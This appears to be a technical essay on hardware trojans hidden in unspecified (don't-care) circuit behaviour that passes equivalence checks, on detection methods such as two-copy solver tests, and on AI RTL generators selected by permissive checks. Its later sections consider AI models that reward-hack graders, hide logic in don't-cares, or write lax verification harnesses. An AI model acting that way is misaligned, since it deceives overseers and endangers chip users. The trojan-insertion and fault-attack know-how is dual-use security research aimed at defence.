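Its specification is complete, with one required output for each of the eight input combinations. But `n1` can be 1 only when `a` is 1, and `n2` can be 1 only when `a` is 0. The OR gate therefore never receives two 1s, so its output for that input doesn't matter. A satisfiability don't-care is an input combination, like this one, that can never reach an internal gate.

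The circuit also has a second kind of don't-care, an observability don't-care, in which an internal signal has no influence on any output. When `a` and `b` are both 1, `n1` is 1 and the OR gate outputs 1 whatever `n2` is, so a designer could change `n2` for those inputs without affecting `y`. Both kinds arise here because `a` feeds two paths that meet again at the OR gate, and large circuits have many such paths.

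Synthesis tools use internal don't-cares to remove logic, but *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can also use them to add logic. Adding logic that takes effect only when `n1` and `n2` are both 1 leaves `y` unchanged, whatever that logic does. A miter comparing the two versions therefore always outputs 0, and the checker correctly reports them as equivalent because they compute the same function.

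Hu and colleagues inserted thousands of such one-bit additions into 11 benchmark circuits with between 446 and 12,625 gates. They proved every altered design equivalent to its original. Neither the original nor the altered designs contained an X, so a stricter rule for X would not have changed the result.

Synthesis might still remove the additions as redundant. Hu and colleagues tested this by running the altered designs through several optimizations in the open-source program ABC. The table totals their results across the 11 circuits and gives the share of the additions that remained.

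| ABC optimization | Satisfiability don't-cares (6,510 additions) | Observability don't-cares (3,631 additions) |
|---|---|---|
| `resyn2` | 47% | 49% |
| `resyn2rs` | 22% | 47% |
| `drwsat2` | 10% | 58% |
| `dch` | 17% | 99% |
| `dch`, higher effort | 17% | 60% |
| `mfs2` | 63% | 53% |
| `mfs2`, higher effort | 0% | 17% |

The first three are general scripts that rewrite logic into smaller forms, listed in order of increasing effort. `mfs2` is designed to exploit don't-cares, and at its higher setting it was the only one to remove every addition of the first kind, but it left 621 of the second kind. Results also varied widely between circuits. At higher effort, `dch` removed every addition of the first kind from nine circuits but only one from each of the other two.

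Hu and colleagues also tested one addition to the largest circuit with other synthesis tools. It remained under all three settings they tried in Intel's Quartus and both settings in Synopsys's Design Compiler. Yosys and Xilinx's tools kept it when they preserved the boundaries between modules, but removed it when they merged the modules into one. Synthesis can't be relied on to remove such logic, because finding the smallest possible circuit takes too much computation and tools produce a good one instead.

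Logic that has no effect in normal operation can still help an attacker who causes faults in the chip. Hu and colleagues added such logic to a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, and ran it on a programmable chip. The circuit encrypted correctly under normal conditions. They then carried out a fault attack, which physically disturbs a chip to cause errors, and recovered all 16 bytes of the secret key.

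This differs from Fern's argument in the second premise. The dangerous situation doesn't occur in normal use, so the attacker has to force it. An equivalence check relies on every gate and register behaving according to its logical description, and a fault attack makes some of them behave differently. For additions of the second kind, the situation occurs in normal use but no output changes, so any leak would have to come through a physical effect such as power consumption.

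Other kinds of analysis may do better. When Hu, Li and colleagues returned to the AES circuit in 2023, they found that every signal in it switched normally, so tools that look for idle logic would miss the trojan. But in simulation, 128 lookup tables never received certain input combinations, and these were exactly the tables that contained the trojan.

### Access to the design

All of these attacks require someone to alter the design. Even if a company trusts its own engineers, outside suppliers, design tools and any AI model that writes the RTL also have the access needed to do this.

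Someone with that much access could also insert an ordinary trojan with a rare trigger. An attacker might prefer unspecified behavior because a trojan hidden there survives comparison with a clean reference, which would expose the ordinary kind. The need for such access is a good reason to think these attacks are uncommon, but it doesn't help an equivalence check find them.

For fault attacks, Hu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could control the chip's inputs, including its clock, which would usually require physical access to the device. However, according to Hu, Li and colleagues, researchers later activated a trojan of this type remotely, from a separate section of a programmable chip that several users shared.

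### Laboratory demonstrations and shipped chips

In each of these studies, the researchers inserted the trojans themselves, mostly into small designs. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, similarly criticize the field's public benchmarks as hand-made and far smaller than industrial chips, which can have tens of millions of connections. A larger design probably doesn't make trojans easier to find. The bus trojan took up a smaller share of the larger system, and when Popryho and colleagues generated trojan-like patterns in industrial-scale designs, the machine-learning detectors they tested failed to find them. Those patterns imitated trojans with rare triggers, so the result is only indirect evidence about unspecified behavior.

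Evidence from chips in use is weaker still. Hu and colleagues open their 2017 paper with reports that trojans may be present in devices that protect privacy, control critical systems and operate weapons. Their three sources are a newspaper story about a possible back door in a chip on the Boeing 787, a magazine article about military "kill switches", and an academic paper whose authors designed their own trojans. None of the three describes a shipped chip with a trojan hidden in a don't-care.

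A lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring because inspection cannot be relied on to find them. Comparing a finished chip with its layout can only reveal changes made after the layout was complete, so it would miss a trojan that was already in the RTL. It can also miss later changes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) analyzed electron-microscope images of chips and identified pairs of standard logic cells that do different things but look the same. Swapping one for the other produced a working trojan that the images did not reveal.

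## Testing whether an unspecified value can reach an observer

If an unspecified value doesn't matter, changing it should not change anything an observer can see. A tool can test this by making two copies of a design, setting the value to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and searching for an input that makes their outputs differ. This works even though an unspecified value has no correct value to compare it with.

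This also works against trojans that conform to the reference. Fern points out that malicious logic must eventually affect an output or a stored value to accomplish anything. The tool can therefore look for that effect without a model of the trojan.

### Dangerous don't-cares and the two-copy test

Fern's definition starts with a list of the signals an observer can read. These are usually the design's outputs, but they can include registers that software can access. A don't-care bit is dangerous if some sequence of inputs makes an observable signal depend on whether the bit is 0 or 1. If no such sequence exists, nobody can use the bit to send information to that observer.

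The definition covers every cycle, including those in the middle of a calculation. Commercial tools that trace Xs look for accidental bugs, so they generally have no setting for a value that doesn't affect the final result but is visible before the calculation finishes.

The two-copy test turns the definition into a formula for a solver:

C ∧ (f[x→x0] ⊕ f[x→x1])

Here x is the unspecified signal, C is the condition under which it is unspecified, and f is the logic that computes an observable signal. The symbol ∧ means "and", ⊕ means "exclusive or", and f[x→x0] means "f with x replaced by x0". The formula is true when C holds and f gives different results for x0 and x1, with every other input the same in both copies. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns an input and two values of x that an observer could tell apart.

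In the earlier line `assign y = read ? d : 1'bx;`, the unspecified signal is `y`, and C is "`read` is 0". If the rest of the design computes `out = read & y`, both copies output 0 whenever C holds, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the don't-care is safe. If the design computes `out = y`, one copy outputs 0 and the other 1, so the don't-care is dangerous.

The two-copy test also finds the fault in Turpin's two-output circuit, where `o2` depends on the unspecified `o1` for the input 01. It needs only the RTL, not the second design that an equality check requires, so a designer can run it before synthesis.

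A design may have hundreds of don't-care bits, and Fern tests them one at a time, leaving the others free to be 0 or 1. Testing single bits this way is enough to find any influence within a cycle. Suppose two ways of filling in all the don't-cares give different outputs for the same input. Changing the first filling into the second one bit at a time must change the output at some step, and the bit changed at that step is dangerous. Leaving the other bits free also covers whatever values synthesis assigns to them.

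A team that can't fix every dangerous bit could start with the ones exposed by the most input sequences. Fern suggests also considering how often those sequences occur in normal use and whether an attacker can force them.

### A module with six don't-care bits

Fern's second toy module shows why most don't-cares can stay in a design. It extends the earlier module, which leaked its key at an unused setting, with a counter that runs from 0 to 4 and then starts again:

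```verilog
always @(*)
  case (counter)
    3'd0:    pattern = 4'b1010;
    3'd1:    pattern = 4'b0101;
    3'd2:    pattern = 4'b0011;
    3'd3:    pattern = 4'b1100;
    3'd4:    pattern = 4'b1xx1;
    default: pattern = 4'bxxxx;
  endcase

always @(*)
  case (control)
    2'b00: tmp = data;
    2'b01: tmp = data ^ key;
    2'b10: tmp = ~data;
    2'b11: tmp = data ^ {pattern[3], pattern[2:0] & counter};
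  endcase
```

A register copies `tmp` to the output. The bits of `pattern` are numbered 3 to 0 from left to right. The braces in the last line join bit 3 to the result of the AND, which lets a bit of `pattern` through only where `counter` has a 1. When `counter` is 4 (100 in binary), bit 2 gets through and bits 1 and 0 become 0.

| Don't-care bit | Counter values that select it | Counter values at which it reaches `tmp` | Combinational test | With reachability |
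|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default line, bit 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | dangerous | safe |
| Default line, bit 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | dangerous | safe |
| Default line, bit 1 | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7 | dangerous | safe |
| Default line, bit 0 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 7 | dangerous | safe |
| Counter at 4, bit 2 | 4 | 4 | dangerous | dangerous |
| Counter at 4, bit 1 | 4 | none | safe | safe |

The combinational test treats the counter as a free input, so it includes the values 5, 6 and 7 and flags five of the six bits. To remove the false alarms, Fern computed the module's unreachable states with the open-source program ABC and added a condition to the miter that excludes them. This clears the four bits in the default line. For larger designs, an over-approximation of the reachable states is enough, because it cannot clear a dangerous bit.

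An attacker could connect the one remaining unspecified bit to a bit of the key. Whenever the counter is 4 and `control` is 11, bit 2 of the output would then be the data bit XORed with that key bit, and anyone who knows the data could work out the key bit. The counter reaches 4 once every five cycles, so this would not be rare. The designer can prevent it by giving that remaining bit a fixed value, and can still leave the other five for synthesis to use.

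### The elliptic-curve processor

Fern then applied the test to a published processor for elliptic-curve cryptography, which has more than 300,000 gates and 11,232 register bits. The processor multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number. The resulting point can be public because recovering the secret number from it is extremely hard.

A state machine controls the processor's calculation. In each state, it sends out control bits that route data between registers and arithmetic units, and the designer assigned X to the control bits that a state doesn't need. Fern inspected the code and found a mistake in state 15, where the code doesn't specify whether one bank of registers stores a new value, or at which address. One of those registers feeds an output, so the output is unspecified too. A trojan could put the key on that output during state 15 and still deliver the correct point at the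 end.

The automated test covered all 538 don't-care bits in the design, taking a few minutes per bit. It found 231 safe whatever values the registers held and flagged the other 307. Computing the exact set of reachable states for a design of this size was too computationally demanding for ABC, so Fern grouped the flagged bits by the states in which the code assigns them.

| Group | Bits | Where they occur |
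|---|---|---|
| Definitely dangerous | 35 | Control bits in states the processor uses |
| Possibly dangerous | 272 | 39 in unused state codes, 233 in a separate arithmetic block |
| Safe | 231 | Bits that cannot affect an output or the next register values |

The trojan in state 15 used two of the 35 dangerous bits. The other 33 were new, although a person had already searched the code for such bits.

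Spyglass, a commercial code checker, showed that the processor never reaches the lines containing the 39 bits in unused state codes, so those are safe as well. It couldn't show that the 233 bits in the arithmetic block are safe, because the processor does reach the assignment containing them. According to Fern, an enable signal stops these values from spreading further, and a property checker could prove this.

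To measure the overhead of a fix, Fern replaced don't-cares with zeros and synthesized the design again. Each row in the table includes the bits from the row above.

| Don't-cares replaced with 0 | Area increase, main module | Area increase, arithmetic block |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely dangerous | 0.04% | no bits in this group |
| Definitely and possibly dangerous | 1.80% | 3.87% |
| All | 8.00% | 3.87% |

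The main module contains 305 of the don't-care bits. Fixing all of them adds 200 times as much area as fixing only the 35 dangerous ones. Fixing the 39 bits that Spyglass cleared raises the added area from 0.04 to 1.80 percent, so in this module a simple reachability check would avoid almost all of the area added by fixing every bit. These figures come from one design and one synthesis tool, and in another design the dangerous don't-cares might save much more area.

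### Unspecified values that no X marks

A queue's output between reads and a bus's data lines between transfers are unspecified even if the code contains no X. An engineer can still test them by listing each signal with the condition under which it is unspecified. For the queue, one entry pairs the data output with the condition "no read is taking place".

Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, tried this on two components attached to a bus, without needing a clean copy of either design. The first was a small adder whose trojan collected data from the bus during idle cycles and hid it in unused register bits. The test covered four groups of bus inputs, each at times when the bus marks its contents as invalid. In a clean adder, none of these inputs affected any output. In the infected adder, the write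 data and the signal that selects which bytes to write affected the data that a processor reads back.

The second component was a serial port controller, which sends data out of the chip one bit at a time. Its trojan let another component write to the controller's registers, and so transmit data, without a valid bus transfer. The test again flagged nothing in the clean version, and in the infected version it flagged all three groups of inputs it examined. The tests took less than a second in total for each version of the adder and less than nine for each version of the controller.

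In both designs, a clean component ignores the bus when its contents are invalid, so a flag was good evidence of a trojan. In Fern's first toy module, however, the unspecified value reaches the output in both the clean version and the leaking one, so the test flags both. A flag there shows that an attacker could use the output to leak something, but not whether anyone has.

### Finding the conditions with deliberate faults

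Someone has to list the pairs before a tool can test them. For a standard bus, most of the pairs come from the protocol document. For other logic, Fern used mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to the code and reruns the tests to see whether they fail.

In the queue example, the code updates the output when a read signal is 1 and the queue isn't empty. If the tool changes that "and" to "or", the output also changes when nobody is reading. The tests still pass because they check the output only during reads. A fault that changes an observable signal without failing a test points to behavior that the specification leaves open or the tests don't cover.

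In a study of a serial port controller, a commercial tool inserted 1,183 such faults, one at a time. The controller's 80 tests missed 110 of them. Fern set aside 78 of these because they changed neither an observable signal nor the record of which planned situations the tests had covered, leaving 32 to review by hand. The faults that changed the most observable bits, for the longest time, in the most tests were ranked first.

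The top three faults all altered the same line, which decides when the controller updates its bus output. They led Fern to the trojan that sends data during bus writes. The rule that the output may change only after a reset or during a read caught both the trojan and all three faults. The next fault in the ranking made the controller's interrupt signal unknown in 49 of the 80 tests. The specification defines that signal, but the tests checked it too loosely to detect the unknown values. Reviewing these four faults uncovered two real gaps in a mature test suite.

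The method is slow because the tests have to run again for every fault, and no rule establishes how many faults are enough.

### Finding the conditions from assertions

Fern and Cheng replaced the hundreds of runs with a single run. Most assertions have the form "if this condition holds, this signal must have this value", and simulators can log when each condition holds. For each signal, their tool uses the log to collect the cycles in which no assertion checked it. It summarizes those cycles as a few short conditions using a decision tree, a machine-learning method that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions.

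For the data output of their queue, which needs two control signals for a read, the tool found four unchecked conditions:

1. The first read signal is 0.
2. The first read signal is 1, but the queue is in reset.
3. The first read signal is 1 and the second is 0.
4. Both read signals are 1, but the queue is empty.

The ordinary two-copy test is no use for outputs, because changing an output's value always changes what an observer sees. Fern and Cheng instead used a solver to check whether the output stays at 0, stays at 1 or keeps its previous value while the condition holds. If it does one of these, it cannot carry new information.

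The clean queue passed for the first three conditions and failed for the fourth. The solver's counterexample included a write in the same cycle, which revealed the queue's unintentional bug. When the researchers added their trojan, the solver also returned the combination of read signals that activates it.

They repeated the analysis on their bus system with ARM's 48 assertions and found 31 unchecked conditions in about four seconds. The solver cleared 27 in another second and a half. Two of the remaining four concerned reset, during which the adder's read data could still change, leaving a small opening for a trojan. The other two were false alarms, caused by data that appears one cycle before the signal that marks it as valid. In the infected version, the solver also flagged the write signals that the trojan used and returned the value that triggers it.

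This takes much less computation than mutation testing, but it works only for a team that has written assertions. If the tests never create a situation, the tool can't detect that the assertions fail to cover it, because the situation appears in no cycle of the simulation log.

### Transitions out of unused states

State machines contain another kind of unspecified behavior. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* describes an audio compressor that stores its state in three bits but enters only states 0 to 5. A default line in the RTL sends the unused codes, 6 and 7, to state 0. The paper calls a step from an unreachable state to a reachable one a don't-care transition.

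An attacker can use such a step as a trigger. In the paper's trojan, extra logic detects when the state register holds 6 or 7, which would require a physical fault such as a voltage glitch. When the machine returns to a normal state, the trojan forces an output to 1.

The search for these trojans doesn't need a clean design. It uses KLEE, a program that runs software with symbols in place of particular input values and so covers many inputs at once. After translating the hardware into C++, the search has three steps:

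1. Starting from reset, it records every state the machine can reach and the outputs along the way.
2. It runs one cycle from an arbitrary state, including unreachable ones. For each normal state the machine enters, it compares the registers and outputs after a step from a reachable state with those after a step from an unreachable one.
3. If they differ, it continues from that point and looks for outputs that never occurred in step 1.

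The reasoning is similar to the two-copy test's. Once the machine is in a normal state, it shouldn't matter whether it got there from an unused state.

The search has to run on the netlist because synthesis can change what happens in unused states. The table gives the number of don't-care transitions in four of the study's twelve state machines.

| State machine | RTL | Netlist from Yosys | Netlist from Synopsys |
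|---|---|---|---|
| Audio compressor | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| AES key generation | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| RS232 serial port | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Test access controller | 0 | 0 | 28 |

For the audio compressor, a search of the RTL would miss ten of the twelve transitions in either netlist. Such transitions can matter in the AES circuit, which generates encryption keys in states 0 to 4 and completes each key in state 4 using the results of the earlier states. In the RTL, the three unused codes lead to state 0, so the circuit still goes through every step. In the Yosys netlist, they can lead straight to state 4. An attacker who uses a physical fault to force the register into an unused code might then, without any trojan, obtain a key that is weaker than it should be.

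Searching a netlist takes far longer than searching RTL. For the audio compressor, the search took less than a minute in RTL, 63 minutes on a Yosys netlist and 324 minutes on a Synopsys netlist. These times include a shortcut that abandons a path when it reaches a state already visited. On RTL, the shortcut made the search 6.89 times faster on average and 10.5 times faster at best. If synthesis has preserved the state machine and the team trusts the factory, step 3 can run on the RTL instead of the netlist. For the audio compressor, this made the whole analysis 1.62 times faster with Yosys and 1.92 times faster with Synopsys.

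The public benchmarks contained no trojans of the kind the search is designed to detect, so the researchers built one for each don't-care transition in the netlists of the audio compressor and the serial port. Step 2 flagged every one, in less than 15 seconds each once the reachable states were known. It raised no false alarms on 18 clean netlists that contained don't-care transitions. This is a good result, but the circuits were small and the trojans were built for the test. The user also has to identify the state register and supply the number of cycles needed to reach every state, and a mistake in either can cause false alarms and missed trojans. The search doesn't detect a trojan that enters an unused state through ordinary inputs, since that state then counts as reachable.

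Fern classifies four bits in the second toy module as safe because the counter never reaches 5, 6 or 7. If an attacker can use one of these attacks to force the counter to one of those values, the bits can reach the output.

### Information-flow tracking

Hardware security teams use a related technique, information-flow analysis, to check whether data can travel from one signal to another. An engineer writes rules such as "the key must never reach the debug port", and a tool searches for violations. The two-copy test tracks a value that should mean nothing, rather than a secret, and checks whether it can reach an observer. Fern expected that a commercial tool from Cadence, which proves whether a path exists between two chosen signals, could also run the two-copy test, but had no access to the tool to try it.

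In the first toy module, the output legitimately depends on the key when `control` is 01, so a rule against any flow from the key to the output would reject even the clean design. A rule that permits the flow only at 01 would accept an implementation that ignores the key at 11 and reject one that leaks it there. The two-copy test cannot distinguish these two implementations. The rule would also catch a leak accidentally introduced by a synthesis tool that treated 11 like 01. But the engineer has to know which signals are secret and write the exception correctly. The two-copy test requires neither, and it can show that a leak is possible before anyone exploits it.

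Some information-flow tools attach a label to the data and pass it from gate to gate. The simplest rule labels a gate's output if any of its inputs has a label. In the second toy module, this would flag the bit that the AND always turns into 0. A finer rule stops the label at an AND gate when the other input is 0. Even that rule would label the output of `a & ~a`, which is always 0, for much the same reason that a simulator shows X there. The two-copy test finds no difference because it compares the values themselves, but it requires more work from the solver.

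### Effects that appear in a later cycle

Registers make the two-copy test harder. Suppose a trojan stores data from an idle bus and releases it during the next valid transfer:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (!valid) saved <= bus;
assign out = valid ? saved : 8'b0;
```

The value of `bus` is unspecified when `valid` is 0. A combinational test covers only one cycle, in which `out` is 0 in both copies, so a test that compares only outputs misses the leak. A test that also compares the values entering registers detects the difference in `saved`, but it would also flag any non-malicious design that stores its bus inputs before determining whether to use them.

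Fern and colleagues ran into this problem with the serial port controller, which stores most of its bus signals first. Their combinational test, which used Cadence's Conformal, worked on the adder but not on the controller. The version that succeeded traces each output back through the registers to the inputs and builds one formula for the whole path. But as Fern describes it, the formula has only one variable per input, no matter how many registers lie along the path. In the example above, it would therefore miss the leak, because it would require `valid` to be 0 both when the trojan stores the data and when the output appears.

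A more reliable method copies the logic once for each cycle, so that `valid` can be 0 in the first cycle and 1 in the second. Two cycles are enough to detect this trojan. Detecting one that releases the data after a thousand cycles would require a thousand copies, or a proof by invariant, which covers any number of cycles but may be hard to find. Copying the logic also requires choosing the number of cycles in advance, without knowing how long a trojan might delay the release.

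A solver can test only the pairs of signals and conditions it is given, so a clean result doesn't cover any others. Fern and colleagues describe the work of identifying these pairs as "still far from complete". For the adder, they could list every input except the clock and reset, because the bus protocol defines when each one is valid. Few blocks inside a large chip have a document that defines this for their signals.

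## AI generators selected by a permissive check

Researchers working on AI-written RTL mostly use a simpler procedure than the two-copy test. They compare the generated design with a reference and use the verdict as a benchmark score, as feedback to the model, or as the condition for accepting the design.

### Score, feedback and acceptance gate

Early benchmarks relied on simulation. *VeriInteresting* (2026) describes the best known of them, VerilogEval, as 156 tasks ranging from basic gates to complex state machines. NVlabs' *VerilogEval Overview* dates the original version to 2023 and a major revision to August 2024. A design passes if its simulated outputs match those of a reference solution on a fixed set of inputs. A newer benchmark, VeriThoughts, replaces the simulation with an equivalence check in Yosys.

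Replacing simulation tests with an equivalence check can change a model's score substantially. In *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab and colleagues remove one module from a real design and ask a model to rewrite it from the surrounding code. They ran three models' answers through the simulation tests that came with each design, and 95 to 97 percent of the answers with valid syntax passed. Under an equivalence check, the best of eleven open models from 2024 and 2025 solved only 23 percent of the tasks. The simulation tests were weak. The median project's tests exercised 67 percent of the code and contained a single assertion. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) also scores models by formal equivalence, using the commercial tools Conformal for combinational designs and JasperGold for sequential ones.

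Other projects feed the check's result back to the model. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) puts generated RTL through five stages of validation, ending with a Yosys equivalence check against a trusted design. When a design fails, the model gets feedback from the earliest failing stage and tries again. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) uses equivalence checking to choose training data. From 87,000 problems, it kept hard ones for which a strong model's code had proved equivalent to the original. It used the final 3,100 for reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

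*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies most on the check. Its reference is a C program, which a planning agent splits into functions. Another agent writes RTL for each function and a harness, the code that connects the RTL to the C function and defines what the checker compares. If the checker finds an input on which the two differ, a debugging agent patches the RTL and the check runs again, up to 20 times. Modules that pass are then used in larger ones.

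In 20 runs on each of 23 modules for floating-point arithmetic, this process ended in a pass 70 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the module. On one module, removing the counterexamples from the debugging agent's input reduced the success rate from 95 to 55 percent.

### What these checks leave open

VerilogEval's testbenches compare outputs with an unusual expression. In simplified form, it is:

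```verilog
assign match = (ref === (ref ^ dut ^ ref));
```

Here `ref` is the reference's output and `dut` is the output of the design under test. The operator `===` compares symbols literally, so X equals only X. When `ref` is 0 or 1, the two XORs with `ref` cancel out and leave `dut`. When `ref` is X, the right-hand side is X whatever `dut` is.

| `ref` | `dut` | `ref ^ dut ^ ref` | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
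| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | X | X | no |
| X | 0 | X | yes |
| X | 1 | X | yes |
| X | X | X | yes |

This applies the rule of a consistency check to simulated values, including starting values. A reference register without a reset starts at X in simulation, and the testbench accepts any value at an output for as long as that X appears there.

On Turpin's two-output circuit, however, the testbench would be stricter than a formal consistency check. Simulating the reference on input 01 gives 1 for `o2`, so the testbench would reject netlist B, which both commercial checkers accepted. The rejection would be only luck, because the 1 comes from X-optimism.

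Ghorab and colleagues do not say whether they changed the Yosys default, which ignores undefined values. They acknowledge that designs with different reset polarities may count as equivalent if the two settle into the same behavior within the proof depth.

They also compared each reference with itself and dropped every task that failed, which reduced the benchmark from 3,062 tasks to 1,114. They did this to keep only designs that their general script could handle, and they don't break down the causes of failure. A register with no starting value is one known cause of such failures. If it was common here, the filter removed many of the designs that leave the most behavior open.

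The C programs in FormalRTL contain no X, and a C function normally returns one definite result for each input. But the function doesn't describe the hardware's outputs while the calculation is still running. For sequential modules, the harness sets the number of clock cycles after which the result should be ready, and the check compares only that result, so the outputs in earlier cycles may take any value. If the harness covers only one operation, the check also misses any effect of data left in a register by the previous operation.

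Some equivalence checks end without a proof or a counterexample, usually because they run out of time. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) describes an AI system that reconstructs readable RTL from a netlist or a complete truth table. The system's checker reports these inconclusive results as "unknown". The paper notes that the published version of an earlier tool, WolFEx, returned "true" when it found no counterexample within the time limit. A generator judged by WolFEx's rule could pass by writing a circuit too hard to analyze in time.

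| Check | X in the reference | Starting values | Number of cycles | Inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | Matches anything | X until a known value arrives | Length of the simulation | Does not arise, but a pass is not a proof |
| Ghorab and colleagues | Not stated | Assumes comparable reset states | Induction to a depth of 30 | Not stated, though partial credit counts only proved parts |
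| Li and colleagues | None in C | Not stated | Set by the AI-written harness | Not stated |
| Tang and colleagues | None, since every output is fixed | No registers | Not applicable | Reported as "unknown" |

### Why selection leaves the open space alone

The concern about selecting generators this way rests on a short argument:

1. A benchmark, a training loop or an acceptance gate chooses among designs by their verdicts.
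2. Two designs that agree wherever the reference specifies a value get the same verdict.
3. Selection by the verdict therefore cannot prefer one of them to the other, whatever they do elsewhere.

Suppose the reference is the line `assign y = read ? d : 1'bx;` and a generator writes 100 candidates. Fifty are wrong when `read` is 1. The other 50 are correct, but when `read` is 0, 40 of them output 0 and 10 still output `d`. A consistency check rejects the 50 wrong candidates and accepts all the correct ones, whatever they output when `read` is 0. Removing the wrong candidates raises the share of designs that always expose `d` from 10 to 20 percent.

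If developers retrain the generator on the designs that passed, the new version will tend to produce the two correct kinds in the same four-to-one ratio. Reinforcement learning with the verdict as its reward has the same limitation, because both kinds earn the full reward.

This argument covers only the verdict's direct effect. A model doesn't learn specified and unspecified behavior separately, since the same lines of code usually produce both. Training that rewards correct designs may also teach conventional habits, such as giving every `case` statement a safe default, and those habits would carry over to situations the check never examines. The pass rate doesn't measure how far they carry over, so that would have to be tested separately.

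Every case that the check ignores still gets some value, because the synthesis tool chooses one if the generator doesn't. Selection by the verdict alone gives no reason to expect trojans in these cases, since extra logic takes more code and earns no extra reward. But the verdict may not be the only influence on what the generator produces. The logic there may be accidental, it may serve another objective such as small area, or someone may have put it there on purpose.

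### Accidental content

*Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (Tan, Meng and Lyu, 2026) gives direct evidence that models fill gaps in a specification in different ways. Tan, Meng and Lyu had a model generate ten versions of each of five designs from the original written descriptions. The ten versions of each design showed four to nine distinct behaviors when simulated on the same inputs. Adding explicit rules to the descriptions reduced this to between one and three, and one round of corrections reduced it to one.

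With the original descriptions, at most six of the ten versions passed the official tests, so many of the differences were errors rather than permitted variation. The experiment shows that a model fills in whatever a description omits, and can do so differently on each attempt. It did not measure whether any of the behaviors exposed data to an observer.

Accidental content causes harm only by chance. The share of allowed functions that depend on the key is a poor estimate of that chance, because a generator doesn't choose among them at random. In Fern's toy module, almost all of the functions that the reference allows at the unused setting depend on the key. But a language model asked to complete that `case` statement is likely to write a constant or repeat a neighboring line, and only one of the three neighboring lines involves the key.

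### Content that saves area or time

Developers also train generators to produce small, fast circuits. *ChipSeek* (2025) rewards a model separately for power, delay and area once its design passes simulation tests. Each reward is the reference design's value divided by the generated design's value, so a circuit with half the reference's area gets an area reward of 2.

This favors designs that use the cases the tests leave unspecified. The circuit for `y` needs an AND gate to output 0 whenever `read` is 0, but only a wire to output `d` all the time. If the tests don't check `y` when `read` is 0, the wire passes and scores higher on area, but it also exposes `d` to anyone who observes `y` between reads. Turpin's netlist B came about in a similar way.

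Keeping don't-cares in a design can increase the reward significantly. In the elliptic-curve processor that Fern studied, replacing every don't-care with 0 made the main module 8 percent larger. Under ChipSeek's formula, the version that kept them would score 8 percent higher on area.

Optimizing for area also penalizes most trojans, because they need extra gates. A trojan that made a design 3 percent larger would lower the design's area score by about 3 percent. The optimization therefore favors leaks that come from leaving logic out, such as a missing gate between data and an output.

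This kind of optimization is much safer with a complete reference. Tang and colleagues let a model rewrite its RTL to make the code simpler, but every rewrite has to pass the equivalence check again. For a circuit that computes an exponential function, the model lowered the optimization metric from 32 to 24 while the outputs for all 65,536 inputs stayed the same. The truth table specified every output, so the improvement could not have come from changing any of them.

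Developers will probably want more optimization of this kind. FormalRTL's multiplier for an 8-bit number format was 37 percent larger and 85 percent slower than an engineer's version. Li and colleagues suggest using the verified RTL as a stable reference while improving its speed and size. The optimizer could then change any behavior that the later comparisons don't constrain.

### Deliberate concealment

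An attacker who controls the generator could combine the model backdoors that Rezakhani and others describe with the kinds of trojan that Fern, Hu and their colleagues built to pass an equivalence check. This would not lower the generator's score on a benchmark that counts only the check's verdict.

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could in principle do this without an attacker. Models trained against automatic graders sometimes learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task (reward hacking). Zheng and colleagues warn of a milder form in hardware work, where a system that uses the same tests for repair and acceptance can overfit to them.

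Reward hacking is only indirect evidence that a model would hide logic in a don't-care, because the two serve different purposes. Reward hacking is a way to pass the check, but a design with hidden logic could have passed without it, so the purpose of hiding it must be some effect in the finished chip. An observer or another component would also have to make use of the hidden logic, as with the trojans in Fern's bus study.

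Ghorab, Li, Tan, Tang and their colleagues report no case of an AI model hiding logic in a don't-care. This is weak evidence that models don't do so, because these researchers measured whether designs were correct, and such logic would not make a design fail their checks. For now, deliberate concealment by an AI model is a possibility inferred from separate results on backdoored models, reward hacking and human-made trojans.

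### Generators that also write the rules

So far, the open space has been fixed before the generator starts. Many newer systems also let a model write part of the check, so the model can make the space larger, by mistake or otherwise.

In FormalRTL, the agent that writes the RTL also writes the harness. There, the agent has to assume that both versions receive the same inputs, require that their outputs match, and choose the number of clock cycles. Li and colleagues include worked examples in the prompt to help the agent structure the harness, but they don't describe a separate review of its contents.

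One extra line in a harness can exclude many inputs from a check. Suppose an agent checks a 16-bit floating-point multiplier and adds an assumption that neither operand is infinite or "not a number", a code for invalid results. Those values take up 2,048 of the 65,536 codes for each operand, so the assumption would remove about 264 million of the 4.3 billion possible input pairs, or 6 percent. The multiplier could then do anything for those pairs and still pass. An agent might add such a line for an innocent reason, since special values often cause checks to fail.

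Models can also leave gaps in properties. Tan and colleagues have a model turn a written description into assertions before it writes the RTL. One of their examples is a circuit that divides a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one. Most of the assertions they show for it apply only when the divisor isn't 0. When it is 0, the assertions require only that the quotient and remainder be no larger than the dividend. If the dividend is 200, each output can take any of 201 values, which gives 40,401 acceptable pairs. The assertions don't mark this case with an X.

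Of the generated assertions that the tools could run, 8 percent in one set of designs and 11 percent in another were never triggered, so they had no effect. Ankireddy and colleagues also report that existing AI methods often produce vacuous assertions. A count of passing assertions can therefore make a design look more tightly specified than it is.

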